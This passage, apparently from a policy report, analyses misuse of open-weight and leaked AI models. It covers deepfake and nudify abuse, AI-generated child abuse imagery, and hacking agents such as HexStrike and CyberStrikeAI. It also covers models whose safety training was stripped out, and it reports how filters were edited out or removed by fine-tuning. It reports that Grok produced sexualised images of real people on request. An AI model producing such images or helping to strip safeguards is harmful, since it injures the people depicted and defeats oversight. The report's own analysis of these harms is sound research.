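Suppression made the attack about 20 times longer, but even 2.09 million tokens is only 0.01 per cent of the roughly 20 billion used in the model's original training. The advantage was smaller on medical exam questions, where the suppressed model and the one with individual tokens removed scored about the same after longer fine-tuning. Nobody has yet shown that the method works on a model large enough to be dangerous.

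Given results like these, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) sensibly advises developers to judge a model before release by what a well-resourced attacker could make it do after changing the weights. Tse, Galeev and colleagues work at Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and wrote the framework with Z.AI, a Chinese company that releases open-weight models. OpenAI ran such tests on gpt-oss, but Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported any.

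## Sexual image abuse after image tools became public

Fake sexual images leave clearer evidence than AI-written scams do, because people often share them and the victim knows she never posed for them. The record of this abuse starts in late 2017 and is probably the longest record of harm from publicly available AI tools.

### From face-swapping code to a phone

In late 2017 a Reddit user called "deepfakes" posted pornographic videos with the performers' faces replaced by those of well-known actresses, and shared the code. In January 2018 another user released FakeApp, a free program that let people use the same method without programming. Reddit banned its deepfakes forum in February, when it had about 90,000 members. The code stayed on GitHub, where other developers kept improving it.

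The method uses one network to compress a face into a short description of its pose, expression and lighting, and two more that each learn to rebuild one person's face from such a description. To make a fake, the program compresses the performer's face and gives the description to the network that rebuilds the actress's face. Training took hours on a good graphics card and hundreds of pictures of the victim, which were much easier to find for film stars than for classmates. In *Automating Image Abuse*, written for the monitoring company Sensity, Ajder, Patrini and Cavalli (2020) report that 96 per cent of the deepfake videos the company found online in 2019 were pornographic. The vast majority of these targeted celebrities.

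DeepNude, an app that went on sale on 23 June 2019, needed only one photo of the victim. It used pix2pix, a method that Berkeley researchers had published in 2017. Pix2pix learns from pairs of pictures how to turn one kind of image into another. The Register guessed in *DeepNude's makers tried to deep-six their pervy AI app* (2019) that the makers had trained it on thousands of pairs of clothed and naked pictures. The model then needed no further training to process a stranger's photo.

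The website had over 500,000 visitors and 95,000 downloads within days. After a public outcry, the makers withdrew the app on 27 June (Sensity gives the 28th) and told people not to share it. They also shut down the server that supplied the trained model to new installations, but copies on file-sharing networks already included the 2.1 gigabytes of model files. The Register found that within days people had cracked the $50 paid version, fixed some of its bugs and removed the label that marked each picture as fake. One Discord server offering the app had more than 20,000 members. On 19 July the makers sold the licence to an anonymous buyer for $30,000.

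Somebody launched a DeepNude bot on the messaging service Telegram on 11 July, two weeks after the withdrawal and eight days before the sale. According to Sensity, it probably ran an open-source version of the app. Users sent the bot a photo and got back a fake nude. The bot's servers did the processing, so users needed only a phone. The service was free, but users could buy 12 coins for 100 roubles (about $1.50) to skip the queue and remove watermarks.

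### Counting the bot's victims

Ajder and colleagues estimated the number of victims by counting each publicly shared picture as one woman. By the end of July 2020, people had shared 104,852 pictures in the two busiest of the seven Telegram channels connected with the bot. This method overcounts any woman who appears in more than one picture, but it misses every picture that a user kept or sent privately. Sensity thought the true number was probably much higher, which seems right because the bot returned each picture privately and sharing it took an extra step.

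The report also says that the number of pictures grew by 198 per cent in three months, which would mean it almost tripled from about 35,000. This is hard to reproduce. A chart for one channel gives 14,942 pictures for April and 24,168 for July, but doesn't make clear whether these are running totals or monthly uploads. If they are running totals, that channel grew by 62 per cent. If they are monthly uploads, it grew by 154 per cent, but would then have held slightly more pictures than Sensity counted in both channels together. The bot was clearly spreading fast, but the figure of 198 per cent seems too exact.

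Once a single photo was enough to make a sexual image, the bot's users mostly chose ordinary women as targets. In a poll on its main channel, 70 per cent of users said they used it on private individuals and only 16 per cent on celebrities. Anyone in the channel could answer, so the poll is weak evidence on its own, but the pictures users shared were consistent with it. Most of the pictures appeared to come from social media or private messages, and a few seemed to show children.

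DeepNude's makers had not invented the underlying method, and a capable programmer could have trained a similar model without the leaked copy. But that would have meant collecting thousands of suitable pictures, and two weeks is very little time to do that and build a service. The cracked copies probably let the bot launch months earlier, though nobody can show how many.

### Stable Diffusion

Stable Diffusion, unlike DeepNude, was a general image model that its developer intended to publish. Stability AI gave the weights to researchers in August 2022. Somebody leaked them on 4chan before the public release on 22 August, and users there immediately began making sexual images of celebrities. The leak made the model public less than two weeks early, so most later use of the model resulted from the planned release.

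Stability AI's code included a filter that blanked out pictures it classified as sexual, but anyone running the program at home could turn it off with a small edit. For version 2, released that November, the company removed most sexual pictures from the training data. This did little good because people could keep using the earlier versions, and many hobbyists complained and did so. According to *Deepfakes on Demand*, version 1.5 still had over 3 million downloads a month on Hugging Face around the end of 2024.

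### Downloadable models of real people

A general image model can draw a famous actress because its training data included many pictures of her, but it can't draw someone who wasn't in that data. People get around this by training a LoRA adapter, the kind of small add-on file that hobbyists also used with LLaMA.

For *Deepfakes on Demand*, Will Hawkins, Chris Russell and Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute tried to measure how many such models anyone could download. They first collected every model tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai, a site where hobbyists share image models. They found 34,439 by the end of 2024, with 14.9 million downloads since November 2022. Their makers had tagged 80 per cent as LoRA adapters.

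The researchers then took 15,349 variants of Stable Diffusion and Flux, a newer open-weight image model, from Civitai and Hugging Face, leaving out those that hardly anyone used. They labelled each one by hand, using its name and description to judge whether its maker intended it to depict a real person. They judged that about 2,080 were intended to do so, and 96 per cent of these depicted women.

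These figures don't show how many sexual images people made. The researchers generated none themselves, for ethical reasons, and an adapter of an actress can produce non-sexual images of her as easily as sexual ones. Of the roughly 2,080 models of real people, 257, or 12 per cent, also counted as sexual, mostly because they were named after performers in pornography. Among the 34,439 models on Civitai, 14.5 per cent had the tag "sexy" and under half a per cent had "nude" or "nsfw" (not safe for work). But Civitai prohibited sexual depictions of real people, which gave makers good reason not to advertise that use, so the share of models that people used for sexual images is almost certainly higher than the tags suggest.

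Making an adapter takes little effort. Some makers reported using as few as 20 pictures. The widely quoted training time of 15 minutes comes from a YouTube tutorial that assumed a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory, and the researchers did not test it. Many people have posted 20 pictures of themselves online, so they could be targeted even if training takes a few hours. More than 1,000 of the "celebrities" had tags that linked them to Instagram, and one of these had fewer than 10,000 followers.

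A few accounts uploaded a large share of the models. Of the 2,804 accounts that had uploaded a model tagged "Celebrity", almost half had uploaded one, and the most active had uploaded 975. Few probably did it for money, since tips for all these models totaled about $1,500.

Uploads jumped in August 2024, the month Flux came out, and reached almost 2,400 in December. The site was already growing, but growth alone probably does not explain the jump, because the proportion of Flux adapters that depicted real people also rose, to 44 per cent in December. On Civitai, 35 per cent of the Flux variants in the hand-labelled set depicted real people, compared with 11 per cent of the Stable Diffusion ones. Flux made better pictures and was easy to adapt, so its release probably increased the supply.

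### Images of child abuse

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity, has legal permission to search for child sexual abuse images and works to get them removed. It classed 8,029 AI-made images and videos as realistic child sexual abuse in 2025, 14 per cent more than in 2024, according to its *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high*. The table separates still images from videos. Its 2024 figures for still images and for the total are calculated from the charity's two-year total of 15,036.

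| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Reports with realistic AI-made abuse material | 193 | 491 |
| Still images | 6,994 | 4,586 |
| Videos | 13 | 3,443 |
| Images and videos together | 7,007 | 8,029 |

Videos account for the whole increase, while still images fell by about a third. *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* reports that AI-made pictures were 1 per cent of the 449,298 still images the IWF classed as child sexual abuse in 2025.

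IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* cautions that the number of videos depends partly on where its analysts look and what the public reports to them. In the table, the average report contained 36 items in 2024 and 16 in 2025, so a few large collections can change the total substantially. The number of reports rose by 154 per cent, but that increase also depends on where people look.

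The count is also too low because analysts record a picture as AI-made only if its source or metadata indicates this, as IWF's *Harm without limits* (2026) explains, and the best fakes now look like amateur photographs. Analysts can't see what offenders keep on their own computers or exchange over encrypted networks, either.

The IWF thinks open-weight video models may have contributed to the rise in videos. Developers released several in 2025, and offenders started using them immediately. Analysts also say some offenders moved from still images to video, though the charity doesn't keep figures on this. The fall in still images is consistent with this. If offenders did switch, some of the 3,443 videos replaced still images they would otherwise have made, so the number of videos overstates the amount of additional material. But the IWF put 65 per cent of the AI-made videos in the most serious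 legal category, compared with 43 per cent of other criminal videos.

This is better evidence that a release caused harm than there is for most of the cases so far, because the analysts read forums where offenders discuss their tools. It isn't conclusive, because hosted video tools also improved in 2025, though the offenders on these forums mostly avoid them.

Much of this material involves real children. Offenders train adapters on photographs of known victims, and the IWF reported in 2024 that one offender was sharing models of 128 victims. One dark-web forum that the IWF examined in December 2025 offered 202 models, including likenesses of child actors and athletes as well as abuse victims.

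### Hosted services and downloaded models

Committed offenders and casual abusers use different tools. The IWF calls open models the "tool of choice" for making child abuse images because they run offline and nobody moderates them. Members of dark-web forums warn each other that using hosted tools could lead police to them, and some forums ban users who try to make such images with hosted tools.

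Schoolchildren who want to humiliate a classmate mostly need a quick tool, and "nudify" apps and websites provide one, usually by processing the photo on the operator's servers. In a survey by the UK Safer Internet Centre, 12 per cent of 13- to 17-year-olds had seen people their age using AI to make sexual pictures or videos of others. In 2024, fake sexual images spread through Telegram networks covering more than 200 South Korean schools and universities. More than 80 per cent of the people arrested were teenagers.

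The largest known episode involved Grok, a hosted chatbot made by a mainstream company, xAI. Around the start of 2026, users of the social network X discovered that Grok would undress people in photos or put them in bikinis when asked. A study cited by the IWF estimated that it made about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days. At that rate, Grok would have taken about nine hours to pass the number of pictures that Sensity counted after a year of the Telegram bot. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the Grok estimate includes people in swimwear or underwear, whereas the bot produced fake nudes.

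Abuse through Grok happened quickly and was easy to see because the feature was built into a social network and the results often appeared in public replies. Because Grok is a hosted model, the company could change it for every user. X first limited the feature to paying users, then said in mid-January that it had blocked edits that put real people in revealing clothes. By then, Grok had been producing these images for many days.

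The number of child abuse images Grok produced is harder to establish. The IWF saw an offender share 16 pictures and attribute them to Grok's image tool. Three were illegal under UK law, but the charity could not confirm where they came from.

Hosted tools are also hard to separate from downloaded ones. The Telegram bot was a hosted service, but it probably ran a model that somebody had downloaded and cracked. Many current nudify apps may also run downloaded models, since an operator can take an open-weight image model for free and charge for access. Nobody seems to have counted how many do this. Until somebody does, it would be a mistake to attribute all the harm from nudify apps to hosted AI, or to assume that better safeguards at the large companies would stop it.

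### What platform rules achieved

Civitai enforced its rules on depictions of children and adults very differently. It prohibited photorealistic depictions of children and said it had blocked 400 attempts to upload models designed for child abuse images, and removed another five to ten models a month. The Oxford researchers found no models on the site designed to produce photorealistic images of children. For adults, Civitai mainly policed the sample pictures on a model's page, so a model made for undressing an actress could stay up if its sample pictures were decent. Thousands of models of real people stayed up.

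The site, its users and the technology were otherwise the same, so enforcement probably caused the difference. Enforcement may have moved some models elsewhere, such as to the forum with 202 models, instead of preventing them. But a dark-web forum is harder for a curious beginner to find than a popular website.

Hugging Face explicitly prohibited non-consensual sexual content and other content published without the consent of the people it showed. Models of real people made up about 4 per cent of its variants in the Oxford sample, compared with 18 per cent on Civitai. This difference is weaker evidence that rules work, because Civitai attracts more hobbyists who make pictures. Hugging Face also seemed to act mainly on complaints, since almost 200 models of real people were still on the site.

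In May 2025, under pressure from payment companies, Civitai banned all models of real people. By July the news site 404 Media had found more than 5,000 such models on Hugging Face, many of them copied from Civitai by users. If these were most of the models that people moved, the ban made a large majority of Civitai's models of real people harder to get. But nobody knows how many people had already saved copies, and the most popular models were probably the most likely to remain available.

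### What the new laws cover

Most early laws dealt with sharing such images. In the United States, the Take It Down Act became law on 19 May 2025. It criminalizes knowingly publishing intimate images of people, authentic or synthetic, without their consent (Bushey and Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *TAKE IT DOWN Act*). Since 19 May 2026, platforms have also had to remove such an image, and known identical copies, within 48 hours of a valid request. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces this duty and has invited complaints about platforms that have no way for people to request removal (FTC, 2026).

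The FTC also sent warning letters to 12 companies that offer nudify tools, and said they could face penalties of up to $53,088 per violation. It objected that the companies gave victims no way to request removal. It did not object to the tools themselves, because the act doesn't ban them. A removal duty helps someone whose picture is on a large website, but 48 hours is a long time when a picture is spreading through a school. The duty to remove "identical" copies also doesn't stop anyone from making a new fake from the same photo.

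The United Kingdom went further in steps. A 2023 act made it an offence to share such images, a 2025 act made it an offence to create them, and the Crime and Policing Act 2026, which became law on 29 April, made it an offence to supply the tools (Tang, *Deepfakes to Deletion Orders*, 2026). The ban on nudification tools covers anyone who makes, adapts, supplies or offers one, according to the government's *Crime and Policing Act overarching factsheet*. The act also requires platforms to remove reported intimate images within 48 hours and brings chatbots such as Grok under the rules on illegal content (UKTN, *New law cracks down on misogynistic abuse online*, 2026).

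Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) creates a separate offence of making, adapting, possessing or supplying anything "made or adapted" for creating child abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years. Of all these measures, this one is the most likely to affect people who use downloaded models in private. Police who find a model adapter made for this purpose on a seized computer would not have to prove that the computer's owner had used it to make images. The offence doesn't apply to a general model such as Stable Diffusion, which was not made for that purpose, and the government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* factsheet says it will not criminalise AI developers. A website operator who unknowingly hosts such a file commits no offence if they remove it promptly after finding out.

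DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) noted that only some of the act's provisions started on 29 June, and that Section 72 still had no start date in August. On 15 October the Home Office published *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026), police guidance on the nudification offences, which suggests that the offences had started or were about to. In November the regulator Ofcom proposed tougher rules on how platforms deal with child abuse material, including AI-made images, with fines of up to 10 per cent of global revenue, according to IBTimes UK's *UK Strikes Back Against AI Child Abuse With Tough New Rules* (2026).

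The European Union's ban is the broadest. Since 2 December 2026, its AI Act has prohibited AI systems that produce non-consensual intimate images or child abuse material (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). The ban covers supplying and using such systems, and companies that break it face fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026). General image tools can stay on the market if they have "adequate technical safeguards", such as abuse detection (Kitson, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, 2026).

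It is unclear which safeguards would count as adequate for a downloadable model, since users can switch off its filter. If regulators require safeguards that users cannot remove, developers may be unable to offer any capable open-weight image model in Europe. If regulators accept safeguards that users can easily remove, the ban will mostly affect hosted services.

There is no good evidence yet that any of these laws has reduced supply. The EU ban is a few days old, and the American removal duty has applied for less than seven months. Counts of abusive images are too unreliable to settle the question soon. A monthly count of the known nudify services that still work, and of their visitors, would help if it were compared with figures from before the bans. A fall would show that casual users were finding the tools harder to reach, but it would be weak evidence about offenders who already have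 a model on their own computers.

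## Hacking tools and criminal use of open models

Unlike a fake nude picture, a computer break-in rarely shows whether the attacker used AI, so investigators have to rely on what attackers say, files they leave behind, and AI companies' logs.

Security testers break into systems with the owner's permission to find weaknesses before criminals do. For decades they have published free tools for this work, and criminals have always used these tools too. In the newest tools, a language model chooses which program to run and interprets the results.

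### What forum users said about HexStrike AI

The developer Muhammad Osama put HexStrike AI on GitHub in mid-2025. It connects an outside language model, such as Claude or GPT, to more than 150 existing security programs through the Model Context Protocol, a standard Anthropic created for linking models to other software. The user states a goal in ordinary language, the model picks a program and its settings, and HexStrike runs the program and returns the output so the model can choose the next step. iTnews' *Agentic cyber security AI abused for Citrix Netscaler attacks* reported that the tool worked with Claude for gathering information about websites. Nobody had independently tested Osama's larger claims, including that it generates custom attack code.

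On 26 August 2025 Citrix disclosed and released fixes for three flaws in NetScaler, a device many organisations use to give staff remote access. Over the next 12 hours the security company Check Point saw members of underground forums discussing HexStrike as a way to find and attack unpatched devices. One wrote in Russian that it had worked, and others offered to sell lists of devices that seemed vulnerable.

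These were unconfirmed boasts. Some of the people posting had something to sell, and Check Point named no victim. A list of vulnerable devices shows only that somebody scanned for them, which doesn't require AI. According to Rapid7's *CVE-2025-7775*, attackers were exploiting the most serious flaw before Citrix disclosed it, and therefore before the forum discussion began.

The most quoted claim is that HexStrike cut the time needed to exploit such a flaw from days or weeks to under ten minutes. Check Point attributes this claim to the criminals in the summary of its post. Further down, it says only that the task can be "initiated" in under ten minutes, which is a much weaker claim.

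Claims about HexStrike-AI became stronger as others repeated them. Toulas (2025) wrote in *Hackers use new HexStrike-AI tool to rapidly exploit n-day flaws* that hackers were using the tool "in real attacks". An AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident database, *HexStrike AI Weaponized for Rapid Zero-Day Exploits Against Citrix Systems* (2025), recorded "real-world security breaches". Both apparently rely on the forum posts that Check Point reported. TechRadar's *New AI-powered HexStrike tool* used the same material but said that chatter was not enough evidence of abuse. Check Point Research's own weekly bulletin, *8th September* (2025), said only that attackers had "quickly tried to repurpose" the tool.

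Better evidence comes from February 2026, when Google (2026) reported, based on its own records, that APT31, a hacking group linked to the Chinese state, had been trying out HexStrike with Google's hosted model Gemini against particular American targets. This does not establish that APT31 used the tool to break into any of them.

### How quickly owners installed the fix

The Shadowserver Foundation, a non-profit that scans the internet for insecure systems, counted more than 28,000 unpatched NetScaler devices on 27 August, Cybersecurity Dive reported. By 2 September the number had fallen by more than 70 per cent, to just under 8,000. The HexStrike story can't have caused much of the drop, because Check Point published it on 2 September. More likely causes are Citrix's warning, a US government notice that attackers were using the flaw, and direct messages to owners from groups such as the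 Dutch volunteers at DIVD (2025).

These figures measure exposure, not attacks. Some of the 28,000 devices were probably safe, because the main flaw works only in certain configurations, and an intruder could have entered others before their owners patched them. But the figures do show why speed alone is valuable to an attacker. If the number of exposed devices fell by the same proportion each day, then after $t$ days it was

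$$N(t) = 28{,}000 \times \left(\frac{8}{28}\right)^{t/6}.$$

An attacker who needed five days to prepare would have found about 9,900 devices still exposed. Cutting the preparation to one day would have raised that number to about 22,700, even if the attacker could do nothing new.

The WannaCry attack of 2017, which predates these tools, shows what can happen when people don't install a fix. The US National Security Agency had developed EternalBlue, a program that exploited a flaw in how Windows computers share files, and kept it secret. Microsoft released a patch for the flaw on 14 March. On 14 April a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue, and on 12 May somebody released WannaCry, which used it to spread from one unpatched computer to the next, locking files and displaying a ransom demand. WannaCry reached more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries within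 days.

Most victims could have installed the patch at any time in the previous 59 days. Britain's National Audit Office found that WannaCry had disrupted at least 80 of England's 236 National Health Service trusts, although the service's technology body had sent out warnings in March and April to install the patch. But Microsoft offered a free patch for Windows XP, which it no longer supported, only after the attack had begun.

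A skilled attacker could have identified the flaw by comparing the patched and unpatched versions of Windows. The leak saved WannaCry's makers that effort by giving them working code. But the leaked code would have done far less damage if more people had installed the patch. The harm from leaking an attack tool therefore depends heavily on how many systems are still vulnerable at the time, which is hard to judge from the fix's release date. WannaCry also spread around the world in hours without any AI, using only a reliable flaw and an ordinary program.

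### CyberStrikeAI and the FortiGate break-ins

AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026), from Amazon's cloud business, describes the best-documented case of AI-assisted hacking linked to an open tool. A Russian-speaking attacker got into more than 600 FortiGate firewalls in over 55 countries between 11 January and 18 February 2026. The attacker got in through login pages that the owners had left open to the internet with weak passwords and no second check, not through a missing patch. In several organisations, the attacker then copied the complete database of staff credentials.

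Amazon knows these details because the attacker left plans, victims' data and source code unprotected on a public server. The files show that the attacker used at least two commercial AI services to plan the work and write the software. They also record many failures, which makes them more believable than boasts on a forum.

A China-based developer who uses the name Ed1s0nZ posted CyberStrikeAI on GitHub on 8 November 2025. Like HexStrike, it connects language models to more than 100 security programs. Team Cymru, a company that monitors internet traffic, later reported in *Tracking CyberStrikeAI Usage* that it saw 21 addresses running the tool between 20 January and 26 February, including a server that Amazon had identified as the attacker's. Team Cymru also recorded traffic between that server and a FortiGate device.

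This makes it likely that the attacker had at least tried CyberStrikeAI, but doesn't show which break-ins, if any, the tool helped with. Amazon's account describes custom scripts and other open tools but doesn't mention CyberStrikeAI. Team Cymru last saw the tool on the server on 30 January, 19 days before the campaign ended. The Hacker News (2026) overstated the evidence when it wrote that the attacker had used the tool "to execute the attacks".

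The Hacker News' *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (2026) covered an analysis by TrendAI in October. In November the Chinese security company ThreatBook discontinued the open-source version of CyberStrikeAI because attackers were abusing it, but other people's copies stayed online, according to The Hacker News' *ThreatBook Kills Open-Source Version of CyberStrikeAI After Hackers Use It* (2026). In December Microsoft linked the tool to a break-in at an internet provider. The intruder got into subscriber records and planted hidden access programs on three servers within 13 minutes, according to The Hacker News' *Microsoft Details AI-Assisted ISP Attack That Compromised Three Peer Servers* (2026).

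The FBI warned in November that hackers were using Artex, an open-source AI testing tool, to enter networks in under three hours, according to TechSpot's *FBI says hackers are using an autonomous AI tool* (2026).

The table grades these cases by who stands behind the claim that an attacker used the tool.

| Case | Source of the claim | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| HexStrike against Citrix devices, August 2025 | Forum users, quoted by Check Point | Claimed |
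| HexStrike trials by APT31, reported February 2026 | Google, from use of its own model | Observed by one firm |
| Commercial AI services in the FortiGate break-ins, January–February 2026 | AWS, from the attacker's files | Observed by one firm, in detail |
| CyberStrikeAI in the same break-ins | Team Cymru, from the server and its traffic | Presence observed by one firm; its role inferred |
| CyberStrikeAI against targets in Japan, reported October 2026 | TrendAI | Observed by one firm |
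| CyberStrikeAI at an internet provider, reported December 2026 | Microsoft | Observed by one firm |
| Artex against various networks, reported November 2026 | The FBI | Confirmed by an authority |

*AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a public catalogue of AI-assisted hacking, listed 289 reported attacks by 17 November. It graded 146 as confirmed, 110 as strong and 33 as suspected. The "confirmed" grade is fairly generous, because it requires only a statement from the main investigator, which may be a single security company, and evidence such as recovered prompts. Only 57 of the 289 attacks were reported by two or more independent publishers. Security companies often have the best view of an attack, but they also sell protection against attacks, so a second source is useful.

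### What criminals do with safety-stripped models

The best-known models used with HexStrike are hosted, so their developers can refuse a request or close an account. A criminal who wants to avoid that can run an open-weight model instead. In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Lin and colleagues tried to find out which models with their safeguards removed exist and who uses them.

Testing every model on Hugging Face would have taken far too long, so the researchers worked from the models' descriptions. They built a network linking each model they had collected to its parent models and training data. They then labelled 1,218 models as uncensored and 1,218 as safe, and trained a program to classify the rest, partly by their links in the network. For example, a model trained on a collection of toxic answers was probably uncensored even if its description didn't say so. The program's results matched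 the researchers' labels for almost 99 per cent of the labelled models, compared with only 74 per cent for a search for telltale words.

Three quarters of the 11,598 flagged models were compressed copies. The researchers gave 55 harmful requests to each of 84 flagged models, which answered 69 per cent of the requests without refusing, compared with 23 per cent for a smaller group of ordinary models.

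Many of the most popular models on the list never had much safety training to remove. Mistral's original 7-billion-weight model, for example, had almost 20 million downloads. Together with six other ordinary releases from Mistral and the research group EleutherAI, it accounted for about 73 million downloads, 40 per cent of the list's total. The total is therefore a poor measure of demand for models stripped of safety training, let alone of criminal demand.

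To look for criminal use, the researchers searched three underground forums for the names of the models they had found. Of the 16,106 listings this returned, only 32 concerned uncensored models. Twenty of those advertised applications such as WormGPT, which was said to run on the ordinary public model GPT-J. In the other 12, experienced users explained how to build a free substitute for the criminal chatbots on sale. The main uses in the listings were erotic role-play, writing malicious code and hacking.

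That small number doesn't measure how many criminals use these models, because the search missed people who posted without naming a model and people who downloaded one without posting about it. It does suggest that safety-stripped models were not a major subject of public discussion on those forums in mid-2025.

The applications outside the forums were mostly about sex. Of 52 websites that the researchers confirmed were using uncensored models, 37 offered erotic role-play and 10 offered help with hacking or malicious code. The researchers classed only 14 of 229 applications on GitHub (6 per cent) as designed for malicious services, and none of those was for hacking. In a larger collection, 10a Labs' automated classifier labelled a quarter of the applications malicious. The lower figure is more believable for its sample because two people checked each of the 229 applications, but the two studies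 also defined "malicious" differently.

None of this evidence shows that a criminal used one of these models to harm someone. Lin and colleagues show that criminals can get these models and that some recommend them to each other, but they did not investigate any actual crime.

### Propaganda and military research

States and their supporters have other reasons to prefer a downloaded model. In September 2025 the security company Recorded Future reported that CopyCop, a Russian network of fake news sites, was writing articles with its own uncensored versions of Llama 3 instead of using Western companies' hosted models. With its own models, no company can read the network's requests or cut off its access. That is probably a larger benefit than getting past refusals, since most chatbots will rewrite a news story.

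In November 2024 Reuters reported on a paper by Chinese researchers, some from institutes under the People's Liberation Army. They had fine-tuned a 13-billion-parameter Llama model into ChatBIT, a chatbot for military intelligence, although Meta's rules prohibited military use. The paper is good evidence that the researchers built the chatbot, but there was no sign that the army had used it. By then, a model that size was well behind the best hosted ones.

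### A new ability, or only speed?

Amazon concluded that AI had made the FortiGate attacker more efficient and able to work at larger scale, but not more skilled. The attacker used only well-known techniques and could not compile custom attack code or fix a failed attempt. The attacker moved on when a target had installed its patches or closed unnecessary connections.

But the attacker also had scripts in several programming languages, which would normally suggest a team of developers. Criminals in general could already do this work, but it took more people and more time. For this particular person working alone, it looks more like a new ability, and that comparison matters more for estimating how many people could now attempt such a campaign.

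The evidence from January 2026 may already be out of date, because models have improved quickly. In *AI Hacking Incidents*, AI carried out part of the attack in none of the 27 cases from 2024, 13 of the 80 from 2025, and 79 of the 177 from 2026. In May, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described a move from early experiments to "industrial-scale" use. Acronis' *BOSSAI* reports that one operator used 12 AI agents to target organisations in 11 countries. These reports show AI doing more of the work, but they don't show whether the people involved could have carried out the attacks without it. *Agentic AI helps hackers level up, even without detailed instructions* (Geller, 2026) reports that CrowdStrike, another security company, expects low-skilled hackers to become much more dangerous within a year, which is plausible but still a forecast.

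An attacker's own history would be more informative. If someone who had only ever guessed passwords began breaking into well-protected networks through flaws with no public attack code, speed could not easily explain the change. To document it, investigators would need to identify the same person before and after, which they can rarely do, or find another server as badly protected as the one Amazon found.

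A controlled trial would be easier to arrange. Researchers could ask two groups of beginners to break into a practice network, giving one group HexStrike and a language model, and the other only ordinary tools but several times as long. If the second group eventually succeeded as often as the first, the AI would have saved time, but if most of the second group never succeeded, the AI would have given beginners a new ability. Government tests of open models measure something different, because they mostly test the model without a beginner using it.

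The trial would also need a third group that has the same language model but not HexStrike. A competent programmer can connect a model to a few security programs without much trouble, and current models can write most of that code. If the third group did as well as the first, the published tool added little. Withdrawing it, as ThreatBook did with CyberStrikeAI, would then make little difference even if every copy disappeared.

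## How long the capability would have stayed restricted anyway

Even when a leaked tool or model gives people a new ability, somebody else might have published an equivalent a few months later. In that case, the leak's effects are limited to what people did with the ability in those months and what followed from it.

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) proposed a way to analyse the marginal risk of open-weight models, compared with either hosted models or older technology such as web search. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists the six steps. An analyst first specifies who would misuse the model and how, then works out how much of that risk exists without open models and what defences people already have. Next, the analyst presents evidence of the risk that releasing the weights would add, judges how hard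 it would be to defend against that added risk, and states the remaining uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues found that existing research was not enough to establish the marginal risk for several kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks and bioweapons. They also concluded that people who disagreed about the danger had often examined different steps under different assumptions. For example, one researcher could be right that a model writes convincing phishing emails, and another could be right that spam filters catch such emails no matter who writes them.

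What people can do without a particular release changes every month, so an analyst studying a leak also has to estimate when an alternative would have become available.

### The months a leak takes away

Suppose a company launches a capability under restriction, and a public equivalent would arrive $L$ months later. If the capability leaks at month $t$, the leak brings public access forward by $L - t$ months, or by nothing if the equivalent is already out. If misuse does an amount of harm $h$ each month, then

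$$\text{extra harm} \approx h\,(L-t) + D.$$

$D$ is the later harm caused by defences not being ready in time. For example, an intruder who gets into a network before its owner has patched it may stay there for a year, long after everybody else would have had the same tool anyway.

The following illustration uses invented numbers. The leak comes at month 1, and misuse causes 10 serious break-ins a month.

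| Public equivalent would arrive at | Access brought forward by | Extra break-ins, before adding $D$ |
|---|---|---|
| Month 4 | 3 months | 30 |
| Month 7 | 6 months | 60 |

$D$ also tends to be larger when $L$ is longer. Suppose defenders need five months from the restricted launch to fix most of the vulnerable systems, and the tool leaks one month after launch. If $L$ is 7, defenders would have finished before attackers got the tool, so the leak adds four months of exposure. If $L$ is 4, attackers would have had one month against unprepared systems anyway, so the leak adds only three.

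LLaMA leaked about a week after its restricted release, and Meta made Llama 2 publicly available nearly five months after that release. The leak therefore brought public access to this level of capability forward by at most four and a half months.

Nobody knows $L$ at the time of a leak, and a single best guess can be misleading. If a leak comes at month 5 and $L$ is equally likely to be 4 or 7, the leak brings access forward by zero or two months, or one month on average. Putting the average $L$ of 5.5 into the formula gives only half a month.

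How long a capability would have stayed restricted also depends on which models count as equivalent. For a criminal who wants a model to write attack code, an open-weight model with the same ability usually counts because users can remove its safeguards, while an equally capable hosted model with good safeguards does not.

### Two students and GPT-2

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 but published only the smallest version. According to *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's own account, the company worried that people would use the larger versions to generate fake news, impersonate others by email or automate abuse on social media. It released a version with 355 million weights in May, one with 774 million in August and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) notes that OpenAI and outside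 partners used the nine months between the announcement and the full release to study possible harms.

In August 2019 Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two master's students at Brown University, published a replication of the full model, using about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. They didn't need anything secret, because OpenAI had published a paper describing the model and they could collect similar training text from the web. So $L$ was about six months. OpenAI withheld the full model for another two and a half months, which can't have achieved much if the students' copy was about as good.

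OpenAI reported "minimal evidence of misuse" and gave this as one of its reasons for publishing the two largest versions. This is weak support for publishing them, because the public had only the smaller versions for most of that time, and OpenAI could not see what people did with those on their own computers. But GPT-2's writing may have been too poor to help a fraudster much. In that case $h$ was close to zero, and the delay prevented little harm however long it lasted. GPT-2 is therefore a better test of how quickly others can catch up than of whether withholding a model prevents harm.

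### How far open models trail at hacking

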